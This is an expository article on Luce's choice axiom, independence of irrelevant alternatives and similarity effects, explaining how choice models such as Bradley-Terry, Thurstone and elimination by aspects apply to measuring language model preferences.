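# Independence of irrelevant alternatives, Luce's choice axiom and decoy effects in language model choices

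## How choices are turned into utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, in the style of "You receive a pet parrot", to find out what language models prefer. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it preferred, telling it to reply only "A" or "B". A model can answer the same question differently on different tries, so they asked most questions ten times. From the answers they computed a number for each outcome, called a utility, such that the model tends to pick the outcome with the higher utility.

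A utility summarises a model's choices, whether or not anything inside the model resembles wanting. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) claims only that a model behaves as if preference orderings generated its answers, which is enough here. A utility should also predict choices that the model has not yet been given. How far such predictions can extend depends on independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer.

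### Menus, probabilities and log-odds

A menu is the set of options that one question offers. Suppose a model picks a pet parrot 70% of the time from a menu of two outcomes, a pet parrot and a bicycle. The parrot's choice probability from this menu is 70%, and the odds of parrot against bicycle are 70 to 30, or 2.33 to 1. The natural logarithm of these odds, called the log-odds, is 0.85, measured in nats.

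| Choice probability | Odds | Log-odds (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 67% | 2 to 1 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 2.33 to 1 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

Adding 0.69 nats to the log-odds doubles the odds, whatever their starting value. The effect of a percentage-point change depends on the starting percentage. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 nats, while going from 90% to 99% adds 2.40, even though the step is one point smaller. Swapping the two options only changes the sign of the log-odds, so the bicycle's log-odds against the parrot are −0.85.

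### From choices to numbers

The most common recipe for turning such figures into utilities is the Bradley-Terry model. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, for instance, use it to place political texts on a scale after a language model has compared them in pairs. If u(x) and u(y) are the utilities of two options, then

P(x over y) = e^u(x) / (e^u(x) + e^u(y))

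Dividing this by the matching expression for y gives e^(u(x) − u(y)), so the log-odds of choosing x over y equal the gap between their utilities. If the parrot is chosen over the bicycle 70% of the time, the gap is about 0.85 nats. The parrot could have utility 0.85 and the bicycle 0, or 5.85 and 5, because only the gap affects the probability. Analysts therefore set the overall level by convention, often by making the utilities average zero.

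Mazeika and colleagues used an older alternative, Thurstone's model. Here the utility of each option wobbles from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the chooser takes whichever option happens to be higher at that moment. For two options with independent wobbles,

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. For the parrot and the bicycle, Φ must equal 0.70, which happens at 0.524. If both standard deviations are 1, the square root is 1.41 and the gap in means is 0.74.

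The same 70% choice rate gives a utility difference of 0.85 under Bradley-Terry and 0.74 under Thurstone's model because the two models use different units. Thurstone's model also lets each option have its own σ, and choices involving an option with a large σ are closer to 50/50. Both are random utility models, in which the chooser takes the option with the highest utility after random noise is added. Bradley-Terry results when the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but is skewed.

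With a third option, the fit can be used to make predictions. Suppose the model also picks the bicycle over a concert ticket 60% of the time, a utility gap of 0.41 nats. If the ticket is set at 0, the bicycle is at 0.41 and the parrot at 1.25, so the model should pick the parrot over the ticket 78% of the time. If it does, the three utilities fit the choice rates for all three pairs exactly.

If the language model picks the parrot only 70% of the time, no three utilities can reproduce all three percentages exactly. Fitting software then finds the utilities that make the observed answers as probable as possible. With equal numbers of answers per pair, these utilities predict roughly 67%, 57% and 73% where the data have 70%, 60% and 70%. The misfit can't be seen from the utilities alone, so a researcher has to compare the predicted percentages with the observed ones.

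### Two ways to observe a choice

An experimenter can only estimate a person's choice probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly, but a language model's can be calculated from its token probabilities. The model writes one token at a time (a token is a word, part of a word or a single character), and before writing each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) labels two situations "1" and "2", asks for only the number, and uses the probabilities of those two tokens before the model has written anything. If "1" has probability 0.63, "2" has 0.27, and other tokens share the remaining 0.10, then dividing 0.63 by the two labels' total of 0.90 gives a 70% probability of choosing "1". The log-odds don't require this division because they depend only on the ratio of 0.63 to 0.27, which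 is 7 to 3.

One query is enough, and an identical prompt returns identical values. But the method has conditions:

- Each label must be a single token, and the answer must come first. As *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) warns, the first token may instead open a preliminary remark.
- The company that runs the model must release the probabilities. Wasson and colleagues had to leave out Anthropic's Claude for this reason, and for the hosted models in their study they worked from the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens.
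- The reading comes before any written reasoning. A model that first works through the question on paper, as many current ones do, may arrive at another answer.

The alternative is to have the model answer many times and count how often it picks each option. This works for any model, including one that reasons before it replies, but the estimates are noisy. If the model picks the parrot in seven of ten answers, the estimated log-odds are 0.85 nats with a standard error of 0.69, so the true odds could easily be half or double the estimate. A hundred answers in the same proportion bring the standard error down to 0.22.

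If a model gives the same answer in all ten samples, the implied log-odds are infinite, so the analyst has to impose a ceiling. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), a language model acting as judge chooses four times per prompt, and four identical choices count as odds of 9 to 1, or log-odds of 2.20 nats. Preferences of 95% and 99.9% will usually get the same value, because both usually produce four identical choices. The study still samples choices instead of using token probabilities, on the grounds that the later stages of training may not leave a chat model's token probabilities well calibrated.

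The two methods should roughly agree when the sampling settings don't change the model's probabilities. The most important setting is temperature. The software divides the model's internal scores by the temperature before it draws a token, so a temperature of 1 leaves the scores unchanged, while 0.5 doubles every gap between them and raises the parrot's 70% to 84%. Utilities in nats are therefore comparable only between experiments run at the same temperature, or after a correction for it.

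### Why each pair appears in both orders

Language models often favour an answer because of its letter or position in the list. If an option is always labelled A, a preference for the letter looks like a preference for the option. The standard remedy is counterbalancing, which means presenting each pair in both orders. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, uses the simplest form, with ten queries per pair, five in each order. An option's choice probability is the share of all ten responses that favour it. Chawla and colleagues also draw the labels at random and use four wordings of the question.

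Pooling the two orders does not fully remove the effect of position, because it can shrink the estimated preference. Suppose the parrot's true lead is 0.85 nats and the first position adds 3 nats to whichever option is listed there. With the parrot first, its log-odds are 3.85 and the model picks it 98% of the time. With the parrot second, they are −2.15 and the model picks it 10% of the time. The average of the two percentages is 54%, which corresponds to 0.17 nats, only a fifth of the true lead.

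Working in log-odds corrects for order bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) takes the log-odds of A against B in each order and halves the difference between them. In the example, A leads by 3.85 nats in one order and by 2.15 in the other, and half the difference is 0.85, the correct value. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead adds an order term to the Bradley-Terry formula and estimates it along with the utilities. Both corrections assume that the bias is equally strong in the two orders.

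They also need finite log-odds, which sampled answers may not give when the model leans strongly one way. If the model replies "A" every time in both orders, both log-odds are at their maximum and half their difference is zero, so the pair looks like perfect indifference. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) compares this to a student who marks the first answer on every paper without reading the question. An examiner who swaps the options on half the papers records a score of exactly 50% and mistakes it for balanced judgement.

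Mazeika and colleagues are less concerned about cases where a model gives the same letter in both orders. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. When the sum is $10,000, it chooses the money in both orders, and when the sum is $1,000, it chooses the car. This pattern suggests that always answering "A" reflected a near tie. The evidence is good for this pair because the answers changed with the sum. Without such a check, 50% could mean either a tie or that the content made no difference to the answer. Won and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting how often the model gives the same letter in both orders.

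### Two options or several

Pairwise prompts are easy to write and balance, but their number grows quickly as options are added. Autenrieth's 144 classroom scenarios make 10,296 pairs, so querying each pair ten times took 102,960 calls to the model. Mazeika and colleagues had 500 outcomes, which would make 124,750 pairs, so they used a program to select the most informative ones. Skipping pairs is harmless under the Bradley-Terry model as long as a chain of comparisons links every option to every other, but the odds for most pairs then come from the fitted utilities rather than from observed answers.

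A prompt can also list three or more options and ask the model to choose one. If the token probabilities are available, a single query gives the log-odds between every pair of options. A sampled answer shows only which option the model chose, not how the others rank.

Balancing positions among three or more options takes more than a swap. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) gives the usual rule that each option should appear in each position equally often. For three options, three rotations of the list achieve this, but only the full set of six orders also puts each option ahead of each rival half the time. *CCD-Bench* (2025) offers models ten answers to each dilemma, one for each of ten cultural regions. Ten answers have more than three million possible orders, so it uses a Latin square, a grid of ten orders in which every answer takes every position once.

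Adding a concert ticket as a third option can change the odds between the parrot and the bicycle, even though neither of them has changed. If the model picks the ticket 20% of the time and the odds between the other two stay at 7 to 3, it picks the parrot 56% of the time and the bicycle 24%. If it instead picks the parrot 50% of the time and the bicycle 30%, the odds between them drop to 5 to 3, and the parrot's lead shrinks by about two fifths, from 0.85 to 0.51 nats.

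Adding a third option to a prompt can change a language model's odds between "A" and "B", even though the last step of the model's computation has exactly the form of the Bradley-Terry formula, as Buchanan and Foster point out. The model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and the token's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. At temperature 1, the log-odds between "A" and "B" are therefore the difference between their two logits, whatever the other tokens score. But this holds only within one prompt. A prompt with a third option is a different text, so the model computes every logit again, and the formula doesn't require the difference between "A" and "B" to stay the same.

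Adding a third option also changes other parts of the prompt. The instruction now has to read "A, B or C", and one of the original two options may move from the end of the list to the middle. Any of these changes could shift the odds between the original two, so a good test keeps as much of the prompt fixed as it can.

Much everyday practice assumes that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same when the other options on the list change. In choice theory, this assumption is called Luce's choice axiom. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) describes services that take a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option. Their customers compare these probabilities with thresholds and across calls with different lists. A researcher who fits utilities to choices between pairs and then uses them to predict a choice among five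 options also relies on this assumption. Experiments are needed to determine whether people and language models satisfy it.

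## Luce's choice axiom and the logit model, 1959 to 1977

R. Duncan Luce, an American mathematical psychologist, proposed the choice axiom in his book *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). Let P(a|T) be the probability that someone picks option a from menu T. Let S be a smaller menu whose options all belong to T, and let P(S|T) be the probability that the pick from T is one of the options in S. The axiom requires that for every option a in S,

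P(a|T) = P(a|S) × P(S|T)

Suppose a model picks a parrot over a bicycle 70% of the time. A researcher adds a concert ticket to the options, and the model picks the ticket one time in six. The other five times it picks the parrot or the bicycle. Under the axiom, the parrot keeps its 70% share of those choices, so its overall probability is 0.70 × 5/6, or 58%.

The formula has the form of a two-step choice, first of a group and then of an option within it, but does not require the chooser to follow those steps. Of 120 answers to the three-option question, 20 choose the ticket, and 70 of the remaining 100 choose the parrot. The axiom requires the parrot to get the same 70% share when the ticket is not offered. This condition can fail because the two shares come from different menus.

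Constant odds are the same condition in another form. Writing the formula for a second option b in S and dividing one line by the other cancels P(S|T), which leaves

P(a|T) / P(b|T) = P(a|S) / P(b|S)

Conversely, if the odds among the options in S are the same in both menus, then P(a|T) equals k times P(a|S), with the same k for every option a in S. Summing over S shows that k equals P(S|T), which gives the first formula again.

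### Fixed weights

Luce proved that if every choice probability is above zero, the axiom holds exactly when each option has a fixed positive weight v and

P(a|T) = v(a) / (the sum of the weights of all options in T)

The proof starts from the formula, which makes the odds of a against b equal to v(a)/v(b) in every menu because the sum cancels. For the other direction, let U be the menu that contains every option, and let v(a) be P(a|U). The axiom gives P(a|U) = P(a|S) × P(S|U) for any smaller menu S. Dividing both sides by P(S|U), which is the sum of the weights in S, produces the formula.

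Only the ratios between weights matter, so doubling all of them changes no prediction. If an option's utility u is the natural logarithm of its weight v, the formula becomes the logit model, in which an option's choice probability is the exponential of its utility divided by the sum of the exponentials for all options on the menu. The Bradley-Terry model is the logit model for menus of two options.

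Weights of 7 for the parrot, 3 for the bicycle and 2 for the ticket give these choice probabilities:

| Menu | Parrot | Bicycle | Ticket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parrot, bicycle | 70% | 30% | |
| Bicycle, ticket | | 60% | 40% |
| Parrot, ticket | 78% | | 22% |
| All three | 58% | 25% | 17% |

Adding the ticket to the first menu lowers the parrot's share by 11.7 percentage points and the bicycle's by 5. Each loses a sixth of its share, because the ticket gets a sixth of all choices. An added option always takes share from the others in proportion to what they had, a pattern known as proportional substitution.

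*Random utility models, assumptions, and estimation*, a chapter in the manual for the statistics program Stata, gives an example of commuters who are twice as likely to drive as to walk. A new bus service then attracts 25% of trips. The axiom implies that driving falls from 67% to 50% and walking from 33% to 25%, even if in reality most of the bus passengers used to walk.

Under Luce's axiom, adding an option lowers the choice probabilities of all existing options by the same proportion. The axiom therefore implies regularity, the weaker condition that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. A chooser can satisfy regularity and still violate the axiom, for instance if a new bus service draws all its passengers from people who would otherwise walk and none from other travelers.

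### The product rule

Within a single menu, odds multiply along a chain as a matter of arithmetic. If the parrot's share is 7/3 of the bicycle's, and the bicycle's is 3/2 of the ticket's, then the parrot's share is 7/2 of the ticket's. Under the axiom each pair has the same odds in a menu of two as in the menu of three, so the odds must also multiply across three separate questions about pairs. This is the product rule:

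odds(a against c) = odds(a against b) × odds(b against c)

In logarithms the rule becomes addition.

An equivalent test compares two products of choice probabilities, which must be equal for any weights to fit. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, multiply the probabilities of picking the parrot over the bicycle, the bicycle over the ticket and the ticket over the parrot, then do the same for the three opposite choices. With the weights above, both products are 0.093. If the model picks the parrot over the ticket only 70% of the time, the products are 0.126 and 0.084, so no weights fit.

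An experiment that uses only pairwise prompts can refute constant odds but can't establish them. If choices from pairs violate the product rule, at least one pair's odds must change when the third option is added, because odds within a three-option menu always multiply. But a model whose pairwise choices satisfy the product rule may still change its odds when all three options are offered together. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm point out that the choice axiom places no restriction on data from pairs alone, and the product rule places none on menus of three or more.

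### Learning from some menus and predicting others

Ten options form 1,013 menus of two or more. Without an assumption linking the menus, a researcher would have to observe choices from every one. Under the axiom, ten weights determine the choice probabilities in all of them, and nine numbers are enough because only the ratios between weights matter.

The researcher can learn these weights from almost any collection of overlapping menus. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm set the weight of one reference option to 1. To find another option's weight, they follow a chain of menus from that option to the reference, each menu sharing an option with the next, and multiply the odds along the way. If two chains give different answers, no set of weights fits the data. They prove that weights exist exactly when the product of the odds is the same in both directions around every closed loop of overlapping menus,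 whatever the sizes of the menus.

This general rule can detect violations that neither the original axiom nor the product rule can. Suppose a researcher offers the parrot, the bicycle and the ticket together, and also offers each of them separately against an umbrella. None of these menus contains another, and no three of the pairs form a loop. But if the parrot is chosen over the umbrella more often than the bicycle is, the logit model implies that the parrot also has a higher share than the bicycle in the menu of three. The model is wrong if the bicycle has the higher share there.

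Options in unconnected menus have no common scale. If one set of questions compares only a and b, and another compares only c, d and e, there is no way to tell from the data whether a has more weight than c. Comparing every option with a single reference puts them all on one scale. For the 500 outcomes of Mazeika and colleagues, this "star" design would need 499 pairs instead of 124,750. But a star design has no closed loops, so the weights would fit any answers perfectly, including random ones, and the design relies on the axiom without testing it.

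### The same formula from noisy utilities

In *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, the economist Daniel McFadden (1972) arrived at the logit model from a different starting point, a random utility model. The utility of option i is u(i) + ε(i), where ε is random noise. In applications, u usually depends on measured attributes, such as the cost and duration of a trip, so the model can also predict demand for an option that nobody has been offered yet. Most later work dates the paper to 1974, when it became a book chapter.

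McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, explains why economists liked this approach. The mathematics is the same whether one person's utilities vary from occasion to occasion or many people with fixed but different utilities each choose once. In the second case, everyone is perfectly rational, and choices are random only because the researcher doesn't know which person will be sampled.

The logit model follows if the noise terms are independent and each has the Gumbel distribution, for which

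P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−x))

McFadden called this distribution Weibull. In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) calls it the double exponential and gives a short proof of the result, crediting it to the psychologists Holman and Marley.

A Gumbel draw is −ln Y, where Y is the waiting time for an event that happens at random, once per minute on average. The option with the highest u + ε is therefore the one with the smallest Y/v, where v = e^u, and dividing the waiting time by v makes the event happen v times per minute. The choice turns into a race between alarm clocks. The parrot's clock rings at an average rate of 7 per minute, the bicycle's at 3 and the ticket's at 2, and the chooser takes whichever option's clock rings first. The probability that the parrot's clock wins is

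∫ 7e^(−7t) × e^(−3t) × e^(−2t) dt = 7 / (7 + 3 + 2)

where the integral runs over all times t from zero. The first factor is the rate at which the parrot's clock first rings at time t, and the other two are the probabilities that its rivals are still silent. At every moment the parrot's clock is 7/3 times as likely to ring next as the bicycle's. An additional clock can end the race sooner, but it doesn't change that ratio.

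The simple formula was easier to compute than a model with normal noise correlated across options, which McFadden considered impractical for more than four options on the computers of 1976. He also acknowledged the formula's main weakness: it gives too large a combined share to options that people see as similar, as the economist Gérard Debreu had pointed out in 1960.

When u is a function of measured attributes, constant odds alone don't produce McFadden's version of the model. *An axiomatic foundation of conditional logit* (Breitmoser, 2020) shows that it also requires translation invariance, presentation independence and context independence. A language model whose answers depend on the order of the options therefore violates presentation independence as well as Luce's axiom.

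### What pairs cannot reveal

A table in Luce's 1959 book shows that his axiom and Thurstone's model with equal normal noise make almost identical predictions for pairs. The models differ more when the menu has three options. In each row below, the utilities give the parrot a 70% chance of being chosen over the bicycle, and the bicycle a 60% chance of being chosen over the ticket. The noise is independent and has the same spread for every option. The last row uses Gumbel noise with its sign reversed.

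| Noise | Parrot over ticket, as a pair | Parrot, from all three | Bicycle, from all three | Ticket, from all three | Odds of parrot to bicycle, from all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gumbel | 77.8% | 58.3% | 25.0% | 16.7% | 2.33 |
| Normal | 78.2% | 60.5% | 24.7% | 14.8% | 2.45 |
| Reversed Gumbel | 77.8% | 62.4% | 24.1% | 13.4% | 2.58 |

With normal noise, adding the ticket raises the odds of parrot against bicycle from 2.33 to 2.45, or by 0.05 nats. The ticket doesn't resemble either option in this calculation, so the change comes entirely from the shape of the noise distribution. An option needs a higher draw to beat two rivals than to beat one, and the upper tail of a normal distribution falls off so steeply that higher draws increasingly favour the option with the higher mean. The upper tail of a Gumbel distribution falls off at a steady exponential rate, so that option's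 advantage stays the same.

All three rows satisfy regularity, as every random utility model must. If the parrot has the highest utility among three options, it also has the highest utility in any pair of them that includes it. Adding a third option to a pair therefore can't raise the probability of choosing the parrot, whatever the distribution of the noise.

Ordinary and reversed Gumbel noise give the same choice probabilities for every pair of options. A choice between two options depends only on the difference between their noise terms, and reversing the sign of both terms does not change the distribution of that difference. Pairwise questions therefore cannot distinguish the two models, however many are asked, although their predictions of the parrot's share of the three-option menu differ by four percentage points.

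Yellott determined which noise distributions make Thurstone's model equivalent to the axiom, assuming that the noise terms are independent and share one distribution. When every choice is between two options, several distributions do, but when some choices are among three options, only the Gumbel distribution does. McFadden and Yellott had each proved weaker versions of this result that required additional assumptions about the noise.

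The paper also derives the axiom from a weaker assumption. Suppose someone can choose coffee, tea or milk, and a host then replaces each drink with k identical cups of it. The total probability of choosing coffee should presumably stay the same. With Gumbel noise it does, because the best of k draws again follows a Gumbel distribution, shifted up by ln k, and the shift is the same for all three drinks. With normal noise, the best of k draws varies less and less as k grows, so the favourite drink wins more often. Yellott proved that among Thurstone models only the Gumbel version satisfies the assumption for every k. The assumption is weaker than Luce's axiom because it covers only menus in which every drink has the same number of copies, while the axiom also covers menus in which only the coffee has copies.

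### Three conditions called IIA

Researchers use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for at least three conditions. Luce's condition applies to choice probabilities and requires the odds between two options to stay the same when the menu changes.

In Kenneth Arrow's theory of voting, independence of irrelevant alternatives means that a group's ranking of two candidates may depend only on how each voter ranks those two. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, violates this condition. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B then leads A by 7 points to 6. If the last two voters change their ranking to B, A, C, A leads B by 8 to 7, although no voter has changed how they rank A against B. The list of candidates stays the same throughout, so the example does not involve adding an option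 to a menu.

Amartya Sen's contraction consistency applies to someone who makes one definite choice from each menu. If they choose an option from a menu, they must still choose it when other options are removed. A diner violates this condition by choosing apple pie over blueberry, but switching to blueberry when cherry is also available. If adding ticket to a model's options shifts its answers from 70% parrot and 30% bicycle to 50% parrot, 30% bicycle and 20% ticket, the model violates Luce's axiom. It does not violate contraction consistency if one records only its most frequent answer.

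Arrow also formulated a principle for individual choice, which is the same as Sen's when the chooser picks a single option. In 1977 Luce described the choice axiom as a natural probabilistic version of Arrow's principle, though the economist Paramesh Ray had written in 1973 that it belonged in a different category. In *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) largely vindicate Luce. They allow some choice probabilities to be zero and prove that the axiom is then equivalent to a two-stage procedure. The chooser first keeps only the best options in the menu according to a fixed ranking, then picks among these with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. The first stage satisfies Arrow's principle for individual choice. If every option has some chance of selection, the first stage removes nothing, and the axiom requires only that choice probabilities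 be proportional to the weights.

### Tokens and options

Softmax, the formula that turns a language model's logits into token probabilities, is a logit model over the whole vocabulary. Buchanan and Foster state that adding independent Gumbel noise, multiplied by the temperature, to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total gives the same probabilities as softmax.

Luce's axiom therefore holds among tokens by construction, as long as the prompt stays fixed. If the software excludes the token "C" without changing the prompt, the probability of every remaining token rises by the same factor, so the odds between "A" and "B" stay the same.

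Removing option C from the text, by contrast, changes the prompt and therefore the logits, so the odds between the remaining options may change. Nothing in an ordinary language model prevents this, though engineers can build a system that does by scoring each option separately. Buchanan and Foster therefore describe the choice axioms as "not mechanical consequences of the architecture" and test them by experiment.

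Regularity has no guarantee either. Listing option C could even make the model more likely to pick A.

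## The red-bus/blue-bus problem and Tversky's answer, 1960 to 1972

Debreu raised his objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book, using an example about recorded music. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (Kruis, Maris and colleagues, 2019) quotes the example at length. A listener can choose a Debussy quartet or either of two recordings of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony, by the same orchestra under different conductors. The listener picks the Debussy three times in five when it is paired with either Beethoven recording, and picks each Beethoven recording half the time when the two are paired with each other.

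These three pairs satisfy the product rule, and weights of 3 for the Debussy and 2 for each Beethoven fit them exactly. With all three recordings on the menu, the axiom therefore gives the Debussy 3/7 of the choices, or 43%, and the two Beethovens together 57%. So stocking a second recording of the symphony would switch the listener's more likely choice from Debussy to Beethoven. Kruis and colleagues give the answer most people find natural, which is that the Debussy stays at 3/5 and each Beethoven gets 1/5. The odds of the Debussy against either Beethoven then double from 3:2 to 3:1.

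### Cars, buses and trains

Economists later used a transport version of the example. A commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus with the same route, timetable and fare, and the commuter doesn't care about colour. Every pair is now a 50/50 choice, so all three weights are equal.

| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the blue bus | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
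| After, under Luce's axiom | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After, by common sense | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Under the axiom, the company could reduce driving just by painting its buses different colours. With nine colours, only 10% of commuters would drive. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026), which credits the bus example to Debreu, still uses the problem to show where its own model improves on Luce's.

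Tversky later gave the name "similarity effect" to this pattern, in which an added option takes its share mainly from the option it resembles. The effect can change the odds between two options and even which one is chosen more often. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) gives a version in which a traveller choosing between a bus and a train picks the bus 60% of the time, whatever its colour. When buses of three colours are offered alongside the train, the traveller picks each bus 20% of the time and the train 40%. The traveller therefore picks any one bus more often than the train when only those two are offered, but less often when all four are. A model cannot reproduce this reversal if it gives each option a single fixed strength and always gives the stronger option the larger share.

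One could defend Luce's axiom by arguing that the two buses are really one option, which the analyst should merge before applying it. Gul and colleagues point out that analysts can't identify duplicates by physical likeness alone, because some travellers may care about colour. They instead define two options as duplicates if swapping one for the other leaves the choice probabilities of all the rest unchanged, so an analyst needs choice data before merging any options.

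Options can also overlap when no two of them are copies. In an example by Gul and colleagues, a traveller likes two destinations equally and doesn't care about the airline. A large airline flies to both destinations, and two small ones each fly to a different one. The traveller picks the large airline 3/4 of the time against either small one. When all three are available, the traveller picks it 1/2 of the time, but Luce's axiom would require 3/5. The two small airlines duplicate the large one only together, so merging a pair of options can't fix the model.

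### Sharper choices between near-copies

Similarity also affects choices between just two options. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) retells a story by the statistician L. J. Savage about a child who can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except for small improvements such as a bell, and the child still hesitates. When a parent insists on a choice between the two bicycles, the child immediately takes the better one.

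Tversky's version compares a trip to Paris, a trip to Rome, and a trip to Paris with a small bonus. *Heuristic Choice Models*, a set of lecture slides by the psychologist Jerome Busemeyer, sets the bonus at one dollar. In its example, people split 50/50 between Paris and Rome, always choose Paris with the dollar over plain Paris, and still split about 50/50 between Paris with the dollar and Rome. These choices violate the product rule. If people choose Paris with the dollar over plain Paris even 99 times in 100, and split evenly between plain Paris and Rome, the rule implies that they should choose Paris with the dollar over Rome 99 times in 100.

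The features that near-copies share cancel out, so the chooser compares them only on the few details that differ. The chooser therefore picks the slightly better one more often than its overall appeal implies. Debreu's example doesn't show this problem because neither of its Beethoven recordings is better than the other.

In 1969 Tversky and Edward Russo tested the idea on judgements that have a correct answer. They showed prison inmates in Michigan many pairs of rectangles and asked which had the larger area. In the results that He and Natenzon describe for three of the rectangles, two had equal areas but different shapes, and the inmates picked each half the time when comparing these two. The third was slightly larger than both. The inmates correctly picked it 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape and 67% of the time against the one with a different shape.

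The product rule requires the same percentage in both cases, because the two smaller rectangles were chosen equally often when compared with each other. The same difference in area produced log-odds of 1.73 nats between similar shapes and 0.71 nats between dissimilar ones. Differences in taste can't explain the gap, since the inmates were judging size.

Thurstone's model can accommodate these figures if similar options share some of their noise. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, write the probability for a pair whose noise has standard deviation σ and correlation ρ as

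P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))) )

Noise that raises or lowers both options together cancels out of the difference between them, so for the same gap in means, a higher correlation makes people choose the option with the higher mean more often. If the dissimilar rectangles have independent noise, a correlation of 0.82 between the similar ones reproduces both percentages. Shared noise also keeps the car's share from falling much when the blue bus is added. If the commuter's valuations of the two buses rise and fall together, the blue bus rarely beats the car on a day when the red bus would have lost to it.

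Most other early experiments tested a looser condition than the product rule, called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two percentages. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, collect the violations:

- Coombs and Pruitt (1961) offered people gambles with different variances, and choices violated the condition in 25% of all sets of three.
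- Griswold and Luce (1962), the latter being the author of the axiom, used gambles with cigarettes as prizes and found violations in 26%.
- Rumelhart and Greeno (1971) asked people which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour and found violations in 46%.

These counts are harder to interpret than the rectangles. When true choice probabilities are close, sampling error alone will produce some apparent violations, and a count doesn't show whether similarity caused the others.

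A later set of gambles shows the role of similarity more directly. Gamble A gave a 29% chance of $3, B a 5% chance of $17.50 and C a 9% chance of $9.70, so all three were worth about 87 cents on average. People preferred A to B 59% of the time and B to C 72% of the time. The product rule then gives 79% for A over C, but the figure was only 51%. Rieskamp and colleagues report the explanation that because B and C have similar chances of winning, people pay more attention to the difference in prizes, and B's prize is much larger. They converted these percentages from ratings of how strongly people preferred each gamble, so the figures are less direct than counts of choices.

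He and Natenzon prove which pairwise choice data can fit a model in which people choose more sharply between similar options. In their formula, the choice probability depends on the utility gap divided by a distance between the two options, so even a small gap can produce a strong preference between near-copies. The formula fits exactly when the data satisfy moderate transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C more than half the time, the percentage for A over C must exceed the smaller of the other two, or all three must be equal. The rectangle data satisfy this condition because 67% is above 50%. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Similarity and Comparison Complexity*, also assume that shared features make options easier to compare for a given difference in value, and their measures predict people's errors in pairwise choices.

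### Elimination by aspects

The Israeli psychologist Amos Tversky (1972), in *Elimination by aspects*, proposed a procedure that produces both the similarity effect and sharper choices between near-copies. It treats each option as a set of aspects, such as "is a bus" or "costs less than $5", and each aspect has a positive weight. Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, set the procedure out as an algorithm:

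1. List the aspects that at least one remaining option has and at least one lacks.
2. Draw one of these aspects at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Eliminate every option that lacks it.
4. Stop if one option is left. Otherwise return to the first step.

The chooser thus applies Luce's formula to aspects instead of options. If w(k) is the weight of aspect k, W is the total weight of the aspects listed in the first step, and C(k) is the set of options in menu C that have aspect k, then

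P(x from C) = sum of [w(k)/W] × P(x from C(k))

where the sum runs over the listed aspects that x has.

Suppose that, for the commuter, the car has one aspect with weight 10. Both buses share the aspect "bus", with weight 9, and each has its own colour, with weight 1. In a choice between the car and the red bus, the weights are 10 against 9 + 1, so each is chosen half the time. In a choice between the two buses, "bus" eliminates neither option and is ignored, so the equal colour weights give a 50/50 split.

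With all three options available, the total weight is 10 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 21. The commuter draws the car's aspect with probability 10/21 and drives, or draws "bus" with probability 9/21, eliminates the car and then chooses a bus by colour. Drawing "red" or "blue", each with probability 1/21, leaves only one option. The car's share is 10/21, or 47.6%, and each bus gets 1/21 + (9/21 × 1/2), or 26.2%.

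Moving weight between the shared aspect and the colours, while keeping every pair at 50/50, covers the whole range from common sense to Luce:

| Weight of "bus" | Weight of each colour | Car | Each bus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| almost 10 | almost 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 9 | 1 | 47.6% | 26.2% |
| 5 | 5 | 40% | 30% |
| 0 | 10 | 33.3% | 33.3% |

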